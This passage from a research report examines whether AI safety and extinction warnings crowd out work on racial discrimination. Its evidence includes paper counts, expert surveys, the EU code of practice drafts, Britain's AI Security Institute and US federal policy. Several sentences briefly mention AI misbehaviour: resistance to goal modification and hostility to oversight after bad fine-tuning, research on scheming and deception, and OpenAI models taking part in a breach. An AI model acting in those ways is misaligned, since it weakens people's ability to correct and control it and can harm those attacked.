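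Prejudiced outputs could contribute only if their effects built up, which could happen if many organisations used the same model. Suppose ten employers each reject 50 per cent of qualified applicants from one group and 60 per cent from another. If the employers decide independently, all ten will reject about 0.1 per cent of the first group and 0.6 per cent of the second. If they all use one model that always gives the same answer about the same person, all ten will reject 50 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second. Each employer is as biased as before, but the gap between the groups in the share of applicants rejected by all ten has grown from half a percentage point to ten.

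One of the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed similarly saw a meaningful risk that whole demographic groups would lose access to jobs, housing or health care, and that the disadvantages would compound over five years.

The hiring experiments are less alarming than this, since the gaps were modest and mostly favoured women and Black applicants. But biases in different directions could still damage trust by giving several groups reason to believe that the same institutions treat them unfairly.

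The step from damaged trust to collapse is the hardest to support. Slavery and apartheid lasted for generations without destroying the societies that practised them. Silva would answer that anti-Blackness is already catastrophic for the people who suffer it, whatever happens to civilisation. This is partly a disagreement about what "existential" means. Philosophers often count a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as existential, and a racial hierarchy that AI made impossible to overthrow might qualify even if nobody died.

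But such a hierarchy would probably require a government that wanted it. Another expert in the survey thought deliberate discrimination with AI was already happening at scale and gave the treatment of the Uyghurs as an example. A surveillance system that reliably identifies members of an ethnic minority for its owner is under control, as was the hypothetical model that refused loans to immigrants. This kind of catastrophe would come from the people who control AI rather than from a system that escapes their control.

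Prejudiced outputs could therefore plausibly contribute to accumulative risk, but they are unlikely to be its main cause. If Kasirzadeh is right, some work on discrimination also reduces existential risk, and the two goals compete less than they seem to. Opponents of racism may not welcome this justification for their work. Silva warns against absorbing research on race into AI safety on the field's existing terms, under which discrimination might matter only when it threatened everyone else.

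### Do warnings about extinction make people care less about bias?

The charge is that warnings about extinction leave discrimination with less attention, money or legal protection than it would otherwise get. Critics often support this with evidence that the people who work on the two problems rarely cooperate, but that doesn't prove the charge, because both fields could grow even if they ignored each other completely.

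In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether fear of future AI displaces public concern about its present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its immediate effects on society, such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about its benefits. All then rated how worried they were about different consequences of AI.

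The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. If the charge were right about attention, concern about immediate harms should have fallen. Participants also worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiment is good evidence that hearing about extinction does not make ordinary people stop caring about bias. It was large, and they assigned the headlines themselves, so pre-existing differences between readers do not explain the result. But participants read a few headlines and answered straight away, while a politician may hear the same message from company executives for years. Participants could also express concern about every risk on the questionnaire without having to choose between them. The charge is mostly about people who do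 have to choose, such as an editor with one front page or a funder with a fixed budget.

### What researchers publish

Research is one area where the two problems compete, because conferences accept a limited number of papers and researchers can write only so many. Silva used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven cover machine learning or language processing, and three cover ethics. One model sorted the papers into AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and everything else. A second then checked the safety and ethics papers, removed those that dealt only marginally with either subject, and recorded what each said about race.

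| Accepted papers | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 (0.24%) | 69 (0.34%) |
| Papers that name Black or African-diaspora communities | 7 (0.10%) | 24 (0.12%) |

Papers on AI safety overtook those on AI ethics in 2025. Safety research grew fastest just after the open letters, from 160 papers in 2023 to 580 in 2024. The letters may have encouraged this growth, but researchers also had a new kind of system to study in ChatGPT.

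Safety research does not appear to have displaced ethics research. Ethics stayed at roughly 5 to 7 per cent of all papers throughout, and the share of papers focused on race rose slightly. Ethics came closest to losing ground at the seven machine-learning and language conferences, where its share had fallen to 4.2 per cent by 2025 while safety's had reached 6.4 per cent. Even so, ethics papers did not become more concentrated in specialist ethics conferences, whose share of them fell from 40 per cent in the first three years to 32 per cent in the last three.

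Research on AI ethics might still have grown faster if AI safety had not attracted so many researchers, and a count of papers can't rule this out. A better test would follow individual researchers and grants to see whether those who joined safety would otherwise have worked on discrimination or on something unrelated, such as making models faster.

Silva's counts also cast some doubt on the claim that the new research is about imagined harms. About 72 per cent of the safety papers concern interpretability (how models work internally), red-teaming (attacking models to find their faults) or alignment training. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, are mainly about control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Much of the rest studies current models with methods that can also be applied to prejudice, as interpretability was in the hiring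 experiments.

### Eight safety papers that mention race

The evidence of neglect within safety research is much stronger. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race in the abstract, six of them only incidentally. None makes race a central subject or names Black or African-diaspora communities. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mention any harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers.

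This result comes partly from Silva's definitions. Silva classifies work on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats the bias mainly as a safety problem of the most capable systems. Most studies of whether safety training leaves racial bias in place would therefore count as ethics, however closely they examined a safety method. Silva acknowledges this problem and says the definition of safety follows the one most common in company policies. That definition is narrower than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

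To get round this, Silva offers three measures meant not to depend on the classification. The first, the number of safety papers that mention race, still partly depends on it, because the classification decides which papers count as safety papers. The other two depend on it less. Of the 254 papers focused on race, only three describe the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. The three ethics conferences published 55 per cent of the papers focused on race, though they accepted only 2.5 per cent of all the papers in the study. The four machine-learning conferences, where most safety research appears, published 12 per cent.

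The study has other limits. It would not count a paper that discusses race only in its main text, or any journal article, workshop paper or preprint. Hofmann and colleagues' dialect experiments are left out because they appeared in *Nature*. When Silva repeated the classification with a different model, the two classifications agreed closely on whether a paper named Black communities, but only moderately, after correction for chance, on whether safety or ethics was important enough to a paper for it to count. One person then checked the disagreements.

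None of this is likely to raise the count from eight papers to hundreds. The result also supports Silva's prediction about safety methods. Several papers found that toxicity filters or alignment training harmed groups such as speakers of African American English, but presented the harm as an ethics issue. A safety researcher who read only safety papers could easily miss evidence that the field's own methods were discriminatory.

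AI safety research could neglect race without displacing research on it. The field began with 34 papers and hardly ever discussed race, so it did not have to take anything from research on race to grow. But if companies and governments rely on safety researchers to decide which tests a model must pass before release, the field's narrow focus could still reduce protection against discrimination. The number of papers does not measure that influence.

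### Two fields that rarely work together

Roytburg and Miller studied which safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, selected those that used at least one of 216 typical safety or ethics terms, and had a language model remove irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its matching terms were of that kind, and as mixed otherwise. Then they built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked those who had written a paper together.

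In this network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same category. This share was far higher than when the researchers shuffled the labels at random, so the size of the groups does not fully explain it. The links between the fields depend on a small number of papers and people. About 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of these links, and removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of same-category collaborations to 90.7 per cent.

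The division is less complete than these numbers suggest. Just over half the authors in the network were mixed, meaning that their papers contained terms from both lists. One stray term is enough to qualify, but the result does show that many people have at least touched on both subjects. The method also can't distinguish hostility from specialisation. Heart surgeons rarely write papers with dentists, but that isn't evidence that either group takes patients from the other.

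Roytburg and Miller suggest that the distrust is mutual. Critics in ethics make the distraction argument, while engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model. They don't decide who is right, but they think both complaints help explain the lack of cooperation. They also see common ground, including wide support for the 2023 pause, despite the reply from Gebru and her colleagues.

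Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined what AI ethics and AI safety papers say about the other field. They found that 95.4 per cent did not engage with it, and divided the remaining 163 papers into three groups. In 72, the writers acknowledged the other field but kept to their own agenda. Another 59 tried to connect the two. Only 32, less than 1 per cent of the literature, attacked the other side's legitimacy, as in the prominent quarrel of 2023. Ethics papers were more likely than safety papers to do so.

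The study also found that the two fields share problems, including opaque models, results that other researchers can't reproduce, and weak governance. Ethics researchers mostly study injustice and harms that have already happened, while safety researchers mostly try to anticipate harm from new capabilities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour joint work on the shared problems but don't think the two fields have to merge. Separate communities can pursue different ideas, and keeping out of the dispute may protect researchers' funding from political conflict.

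The harm from keeping the two fields separate is easier to show than any competition between them for money. Each field reinvents methods that the other already has, and both can neglect problems they share. This supports the continuity view's case for shared methods and institutions, but it isn't evidence that either field takes funding from the other.

### How experts rank discrimination

If experts ranked discrimination low among AI risks, that might suggest that warnings about catastrophe had changed the field's priorities. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers.

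For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. For discrimination, the scale ran from noticeable bias at the lowest level to "apartheid-like conditions" at the fourth and systemic oppression across the world at the fifth. All the experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most.

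| Place | Most severe if current practices continue (mean score out of 5) | Most often among experts' top three concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous capabilities (3.49) | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) |
| 2 | Competition between developers or states (3.49) | Concentration of power (23.5%) |
| 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks (3.49) | Disinformation and influence (22.1%) |
| 4 | Concentration of power (3.47) | Loss of a shared reality (21.6%) |
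| 5 | False information (3.44) | Dangerous capabilities (21.6%) |

Neither top five includes discrimination or AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes, which is the listed risk closest to the control problem. However, the definition of dangerous capabilities also covers harm from such systems. The experts worried mainly about what people and companies might do with AI. This does not fit a simple story in which fear of runaway machines has pushed discrimination aside.

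The rankings are also less decisive than they look. Only 0.05 points separate the first and fifth most severe risks. If the experts had spread their choices evenly, each risk would have been a top-three concern for 12.5 per cent of them, and the most frequently chosen risk got only about twice that share. The survey also split prejudice among three risks: unfair discrimination, toxic content and unequal performance across groups. An expert worried about all three would have had no choices left for anything else, so concern about prejudice in general may look weaker than it was.

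The experts did not think the low-ranked risks were small. They gave each of the 24 risks, including discrimination, more than a 5 per cent chance of reaching the catastrophic level by 2030, even if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. These figures are opinions, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities of disaster than forecasters with good records do. Most participants also lived in Europe or North America.

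The experts disagreed about what makes a risk urgent. One who chose unequal performance as a top concern pointed out that biased systems already influenced court decisions, organ allocation and emergency medicine, without any "speculative breakthroughs". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the same study, lists health care among the sectors that experts considered highly vulnerable to discrimination. A scale that gives most weight to possible deaths in the millions tends to rank such harms below a pandemic started with AI, even if the pandemic never happens.

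The survey measured its respondents' priorities only once, after the 2023 letters, so it can't show that warnings about extinction changed their minds. It also had no question about how easily each risk could be reduced. A government could accept the ranking and still spend its next million on discrimination if it knew how to audit hiring software but not how to control a superintelligence.

Successive drafts of AI laws offer a more direct test of displacement than surveys or counts of papers, because anyone can compare the drafts and see whether discrimination was covered at the start and who argued for removing it.

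## How discrimination became optional in the EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but it left much of the detail about the most capable models to a code of practice. Independent experts wrote the code and published three drafts before the final text of July 2025. The first two drafts required every signatory to assess the risks of both large-scale discrimination and loss of control. The third removed discrimination from the required list but kept loss of control.

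### What the Act requires

The Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build with them. Claude 4 Sonnet is a model, and recruitment software that runs on it is a system. All providers of general-purpose models, meaning the companies that put them on the market, have duties on documentation and copyright, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have four more duties, which the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes from the Act:

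1. They must test the model with up-to-date methods, including attacks designed to expose its faults.
2. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level.
3. They must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.
4. They must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic). The Commission can add other models. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting of the safety rules said they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

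The legal definition of systemic risk appears in the final safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. It has three parts:

1. The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
2. The risk has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm. The harm can be to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
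3. The risk can spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the models.

Discrimination easily meets the second condition if thousands of employers use the same biased model, since freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right in EU law. The first condition is harder to meet, because much weaker models discriminate too.

Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way and may face closer scrutiny, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing, and Meta had refused,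 as *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* records.

For each risk on the required list, a signatory must work out how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the signatory must reduce the risk and assess it again. Signatories must also report the results to the AI Office, and they must normally bring in independent evaluators.

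### Discrimination in the four versions

The first draft's list of systemic risks included cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*. CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of the Center for Democracy and Technology, complained that discrimination came last and was defined too narrowly. The category covered only discrimination that was both "large-scale" and "illegal". CDT Europe feared that "large-scale" would exclude small minorities, whom discrimination law is meant to protect. It objected to "illegal" because nobody yet knew exactly how discrimination law applied to AI models, and because no other risk on the list had to be illegal to count.

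The drafters kept both words in the second draft. They gave two examples of the risk: models making high-stakes decisions about large numbers of people, and models passing on their biases to the many products built on them. They also excluded intentional misuse, so the category would have covered a model that discriminated when its developer didn't want it to, but not the hypothetical lender who orders a model to refuse loans to immigrants.

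The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed only one of the five risks, discrimination, from the required list.

| Version | Discrimination | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Required, if large-scale and illegal | Required |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Required, with intentional misuse excluded | Required, as "loss of human oversight" |
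| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | On a second list, for "potential consideration" | Required |
| Final text, 10 July 2025 | An example to draw on when looking for further risks | Required |

The final text names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
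- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Calling discrimination "optional" is a slight simplification. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks by compiling a list of candidates under five headings. One heading is fundamental rights, and non-discrimination is among the examples they must draw on. This is firmer than the third draft's "potential consideration", but a candidate becomes a systemic risk only if the company judges that it meets all three parts of the legal definition.

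A signatory would have to consider, for example, the dialect bias that Hofmann and colleagues found, and would then ask whether it was specific to the most advanced capabilities. GPT-2 had the same kind of bias, so the company could plausibly answer no and go no further. Hateful content, another of the examples, raises the same difficulty. Grok praised Hitler two days before the final code appeared, but Tay produced similar posts in 2016 with far cruder technology.

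### Why the drafters removed it

In the third draft, the drafters explained that they had narrowed the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called some of the omitted risks serious but thought that other laws and other parts of the AI Act dealt with them better. The joint letter in the 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*, which CDT Europe and the Ada Lovelace Institute also signed, reports two related arguments. One was that risks to fundamental rights show up more clearly in finished systems than in models. The other was that companies would find it easier to comply if the code resembled their existing safety frameworks.

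The drafters were applying the separate view. They treated loss of control as a danger that comes with advanced capabilities and is therefore the responsibility of the model's developer. They saw discrimination as depending on what people use a model for, so they thought the companies that build and use hiring software should deal with it.

The résumé experiments give this some support, because large gaps appeared only after Karvonen and Marks added details of a particular employer to the prompt. A developer testing a model before release cannot try every employer's prompt, but the recruitment company knows which prompt it will use and can test that one.

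The legal argument is less consistent than it looks. In the second draft, the drafters stated that they had chosen the required risks using several considerations, including whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities and whether a model's developer could assess it. They evidently thought then that discrimination was suitable for the list. Less than three months later, with no change to the Act, they had decided otherwise.

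It is also unclear how strictly to read "specific". Cyberattacks and manipulation are much older than language models, so the word can't refer only to risks that advanced models alone pose. The final text includes cyberattacks partly because models could make them significantly easier or more damaging. If making an old problem much worse is enough, the risk of one model spreading the same bias across thousands of employers might also qualify.

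Loss of control stayed on the list when discrimination left it, which resembles the displacement that critics of extinction warnings had predicted. Bengio, who had signed both 2023 statements about catastrophic risk, chaired one of the working groups. Neither fact shows that concern about future AI pushed discrimination out. The drafters could have kept all five risks, as they had in the second draft, and their published reasons do not include a claim that extinction matters more. The 5Rights letter suggests that discrimination was removed because the drafters were under "huge pressure" to shorten the code so that more companies would sign.

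### The critics' answer

The people who had negotiated the Act, including members of the European Parliament, objected in a letter to the Commission in March 2025. According to the 5Rights letter, they considered risks to fundamental rights systemic by nature and saw no need to narrow them further. Their view is some evidence of what the legislators intended, but courts interpret the enacted text, which contains the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities".

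CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that the drafters added a requirement. A model already had to be powerful enough to fall under the rules, and the draft also required each risk to result from that power. The Act's introductory recitals, which explain its purpose, list harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that general-purpose models can pose, and describe systemic risk as growing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

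Reach matters a great deal for discrimination, because even a crude model can shut the same applicants out of many jobs if many employers use it. In the final text, Samwald and colleagues list reach only as a "contributing" characteristic of systemic risks, while being specific to advanced capabilities is an "essential" one.

CDT also disputes the claim that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities. It cites the dialect research, in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. This is good evidence that capability can make covert bias worse, but it doesn't show that the bias is specific to advanced models.

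The 5Rights letter adds that developers influence bias when they pretrain and fine-tune a model, before any employer uses it. Wang, Shen and Thaler found that safety training can strengthen hiring biases, which supports the letter's point because a recruitment company has no part in that training.

The critics' position applies the continuity view to law, since they wanted the same tests, outside evaluators and limits on release to cover both discrimination and loss of control. CDT particularly valued the third draft's requirement that companies define an unacceptable level for each listed risk, but regretted that the requirement would not apply to fundamental rights.

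CDT Europe's comments on the first draft had been closer to the separate view. They called the draft's priorities "backwards" for putting speculative dangers ahead of existing harms, and described loss of control as "fuzzily conceptualised". They also doubted that models added much to the risk of cyberattacks, a position that was easier to defend in 2024 than in 2026, after OpenAI's models took part in the breach of Hugging Face.

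Neither side relied on the symptom view, but the final text allows for it. It lists "discriminatory bias" among the tendencies that might give rise to systemic risk, alongside misalignment and resistance to having goals modified. A company could therefore test for prejudice as a possible warning sign when it assesses loss of control, though the code does not require this. Domingues and colleagues have since given companies a reason to run such tests, because they found that bad fine-tuning made models both more prejudiced and more hostile to oversight.

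### What the rules on hiring cover

The drafters could point to other protections. The Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including software for choosing job applicants, and an employer who discriminates breaks EU equality law whether or not a model made the decision.

CDT describes three main duties that apply to high-risk systems:

- The system's provider must manage foreseeable risks, including risks to fundamental rights.
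- The provider must check the data used to develop the system for biases that could lead to discrimination.
- Public authorities and some private companies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use the system.

CDT finds gaps in all three. The duty to manage risks covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. CDT concludes that this duty would not cover bias that originates in the underlying model. CDT also thinks the data rules apply to the model's training only when the same company provides both the model and the system. The third duty does not apply to most private employers. None of these duties apply to a system outside the high-risk categories, even if it runs on one of the most powerful models.

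CDT's reading of the first duty may be too pessimistic. A recruitment company can make design decisions, such as changing its prompt, adding a check on the results or choosing a different model. But the experiments suggest that it would struggle to fix the problem with a prompt alone. Karvonen and Marks's more successful edit required access to the model's internal activity, which the developers of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini have but their customers don't. The résumé research therefore supports both sides, because the recruitment company is better placed to find the bias but the developer is better placed to remove it.

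The code's transparency chapter, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, gives a company that builds on a model the right to ask the developer for the information it needs to understand the model's limits and comply with the Act. The developer normally has 14 days to answer. A recruitment company could use this right to ask for the results of bias tests, but a developer that had decided discrimination was not a systemic risk might have none.

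The other laws the drafters mentioned also have limits. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments that cover fundamental rights, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This requirement could cover a chatbot inside a large social network, such as Grok on X, but not a model that employers rent to sort job applications. The Digital Markets Act applies only to companies the EU has designated as gatekeepers, and CDT notes that it contains no specific duties on fundamental rights.

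A developer that never had to test its model for discrimination before release may still have to report a serious case of it afterwards because, as CDT points out, the Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. But a single rejected applicant has little chance of discovering such a case.

### Enforcement and delay

The duties on model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the drafters named as examples of models with systemic risk.

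The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply to hiring software in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months. Any delay would weaken the drafters' argument for leaving discrimination to the rules on how companies use AI. Until those rules apply, a biased hiring system can reach employers without the Act requiring the model's developer or the software's provider to test it for discrimination.

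The drafters wanted the code reviewed regularly, for example every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027. A review could restore discrimination to the required list. But in their closing statement they also urged the Commission to declare that the duties cover only risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities", which would make restoring discrimination less likely.

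## Bias left out of safety in Britain, the United States and company frameworks

The third draft of the EU code at least kept discrimination among the risks that a company should consider. A month earlier, the British government had dropped bias from the work of its AI safety institute.

### Britain renames its institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023. He wanted it to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* (2025).

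On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* (2025), he argued that its staff were scientists rather than politicians, so they were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". They would study whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how it could undermine human control. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that the institute no longer seemed focused on AI running amok. Kyle's speech contradicts this, since he called losing control of advanced AI catastrophic and said it "must be avoided at all costs".

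Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the institute would concentrate on "serious AI risks with security implications", while his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. The Challenge supported new ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and the assurance work was meant to help organisations across the economy adopt AI responsibly.

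Neither programme is a close substitute for the institute, which Kyle instructed to test AI models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Support for new solutions might help a company fix a biased hiring tool, but the government would not learn from it whether the latest model discriminates. The institute has moved to the Cabinet Office from the department that Kyle said was handling bias.

Kyle also denied that much had changed. In a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he wrote that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. Both claims are hard to reconcile with Sunak's description. Meyer points out that the institute had also invited grant applications on societal risks, including biased AI in transport and emergency services.

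Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent AI research institute in London, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" about the explicit removal of bias. He said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to deal with it. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI. This should have worried Kyle too, because he had justified the government institute's security work partly by saying that businesses needed to trust the technology.

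Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, raised a different objection, which did not mention bias. Khlaaf welcomed signs that the government's renamed institute might investigate the risks of using AI in defence, but warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could lead to systems being approved before they were ready, and wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships. The government's press release on the renaming, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models such an institute would need to test. If Khlaaf is right, dropping bias does not ensure that the remaining work will be rigorous.

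### The American order against "woke AI"

In the United States, the federal government kept bias among its demands on developers but changed what counted as bias. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Agencies may buy only models developed according to two principles:

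- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

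The order's definition of DEI covers discrimination by race or sex, the distortion of facts about either, the manipulation of how models represent racial groups or the sexes, and concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Under this definition, an attempt to correct a model's prejudice can count as prejudice. The order's first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers in pictures because its developer had put diversity ahead of accuracy. Brookings describes Trump's view as the inverse of the Biden administration's, which emphasised protection against unlawful discrimination, particularly when the government used AI.

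The hiring experiments give Trump's complaint some support, since most of the gaps favoured Black and female applicants. A rule against discrimination by race or sex should cover such cases.

But the neutrality principle forbids only judgments that developers build in intentionally. Nobody at OpenAI decided that GPT-4 should link African American English with rudeness, so a developer who leaves that prejudice alone has not broken the rule. A developer who trains a model to treat the dialects equally has made a deliberate choice, which an official who considers "unconscious bias" an ideological concept could object to. The developer could defend the correction as more accurate or disclose it to users, which the order allows, but the rule still makes it safer to leave an inherited prejudice in place than to correct it.

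### From the order to the contracts

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Russell Vought (2025), director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Sellers must provide at least a usage policy, a summary of the model and its tests, guidance for users and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies can also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests and details of any changes made to comply with another government's regulations. A company that had adjusted its model to satisfy European rules on discrimination might therefore have to disclose the change to an American agency.

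The demands on sellers then diverged. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, wrote a standard contract clause for AI. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia complained about its drafts, and the "unbiased AI principles" were among the disputed points (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version is milder (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The Pentagon kept both principles and made them mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

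| Date | Document | What it requires on political slant |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | Executive order | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" |
| 11 December 2025 | Budget office memo | The same principle, without the words "such as DEI" |
| 19 October 2026 | GSA contract clause takes effect | "Reasonable efforts" to make answers accurate and objective; the ban on ideological judgments is gone, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
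| 20 October 2026 | Pentagon memo | Compliance with both original principles, with model contract language |

Enforcement had been weak before these last two steps. Hickok (2026) objected in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that companies could evaluate their own models and that users' complaints went to the seller instead of the government. Agencies had to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most leading developers already had contracts. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation warned the budget office that Grok violated the order, citing its posts about South Africa and the Holocaust. Grok still remained in wide federal use, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people. The administration is not enforcing neutrality consistently, since it tolerates this use of Grok but objects to AI depictions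 of diverse Vikings.

The order also assumes that developers can choose a model's politics. Musk's failed attempts to write a better system prompt for Grok suggest that this is harder than it looks. The order does tell officials to allow for technical limitations, but a government that wants neutral models, however it defines neutrality, still depends on developers who can make a model behave as they intend. Trump's officials and the people they call woke therefore share an interest in solving the narrow alignment problem.

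The GSA clause also treats bias and control together in one reporting requirement. According to Will, a contractor must tell the government within seven days about any material change that makes a model's outputs substantially more biased or less truthful, or that weakens its safety guardrails. This requirement is close to what the continuity view recommends, though the government decides what counts as bias.

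### Fairness disappears from the standards institute

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary guidance that many companies use. Its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) lists being "fair with their harmful biases managed" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI systems, along with safety and security. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to DEI, misinformation and climate change. This would not necessarily affect the passage on harmful bias, but Trump's order that same day defined DEI broadly enough that it might. In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, called the SI Risk Management Framework, where "SI" stands for "super intelligence".

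NIST had already changed its agreement with researchers who worked with the US AI Safety Institute. The earlier version encouraged them to look for bias and discrimination in models' outputs. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science*, recounts that in the new version NIST asked them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias" and removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of expected skills.

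The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later in 2025, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* (2026) notes. Its consortium of outside organisations lost "safety" from its name in May 2026. NIST announced six task groups for the renamed consortium, including a revived one on chemical and biological security. None of the groups is mainly about discrimination, and the only one with "bias" in its name focuses on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks on models used for intelligence analysis.

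### What American law still covers

Trump's order applies to federal purchases, so it does not change the law for private employers. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can be liable for a selection method that disproportionately excludes one race or sex and is not necessary for the job, even if nobody intended to discriminate. This rule matters particularly when employers use language models, because a rejected applicant could hardly prove intent.

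In April 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue, but they first have to find out that a model treated them unfairly. Some states have added their own rules. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026, for example, bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. Protection against a biased model therefore depends heavily on where an applicant lives and whether someone can afford to investigate.

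### Why company frameworks have no threshold for discrimination

Leading developers publish their own rules for handling dangerous models, often under names such as "frontier safety framework" or "responsible scaling policy". Most work roughly as follows:

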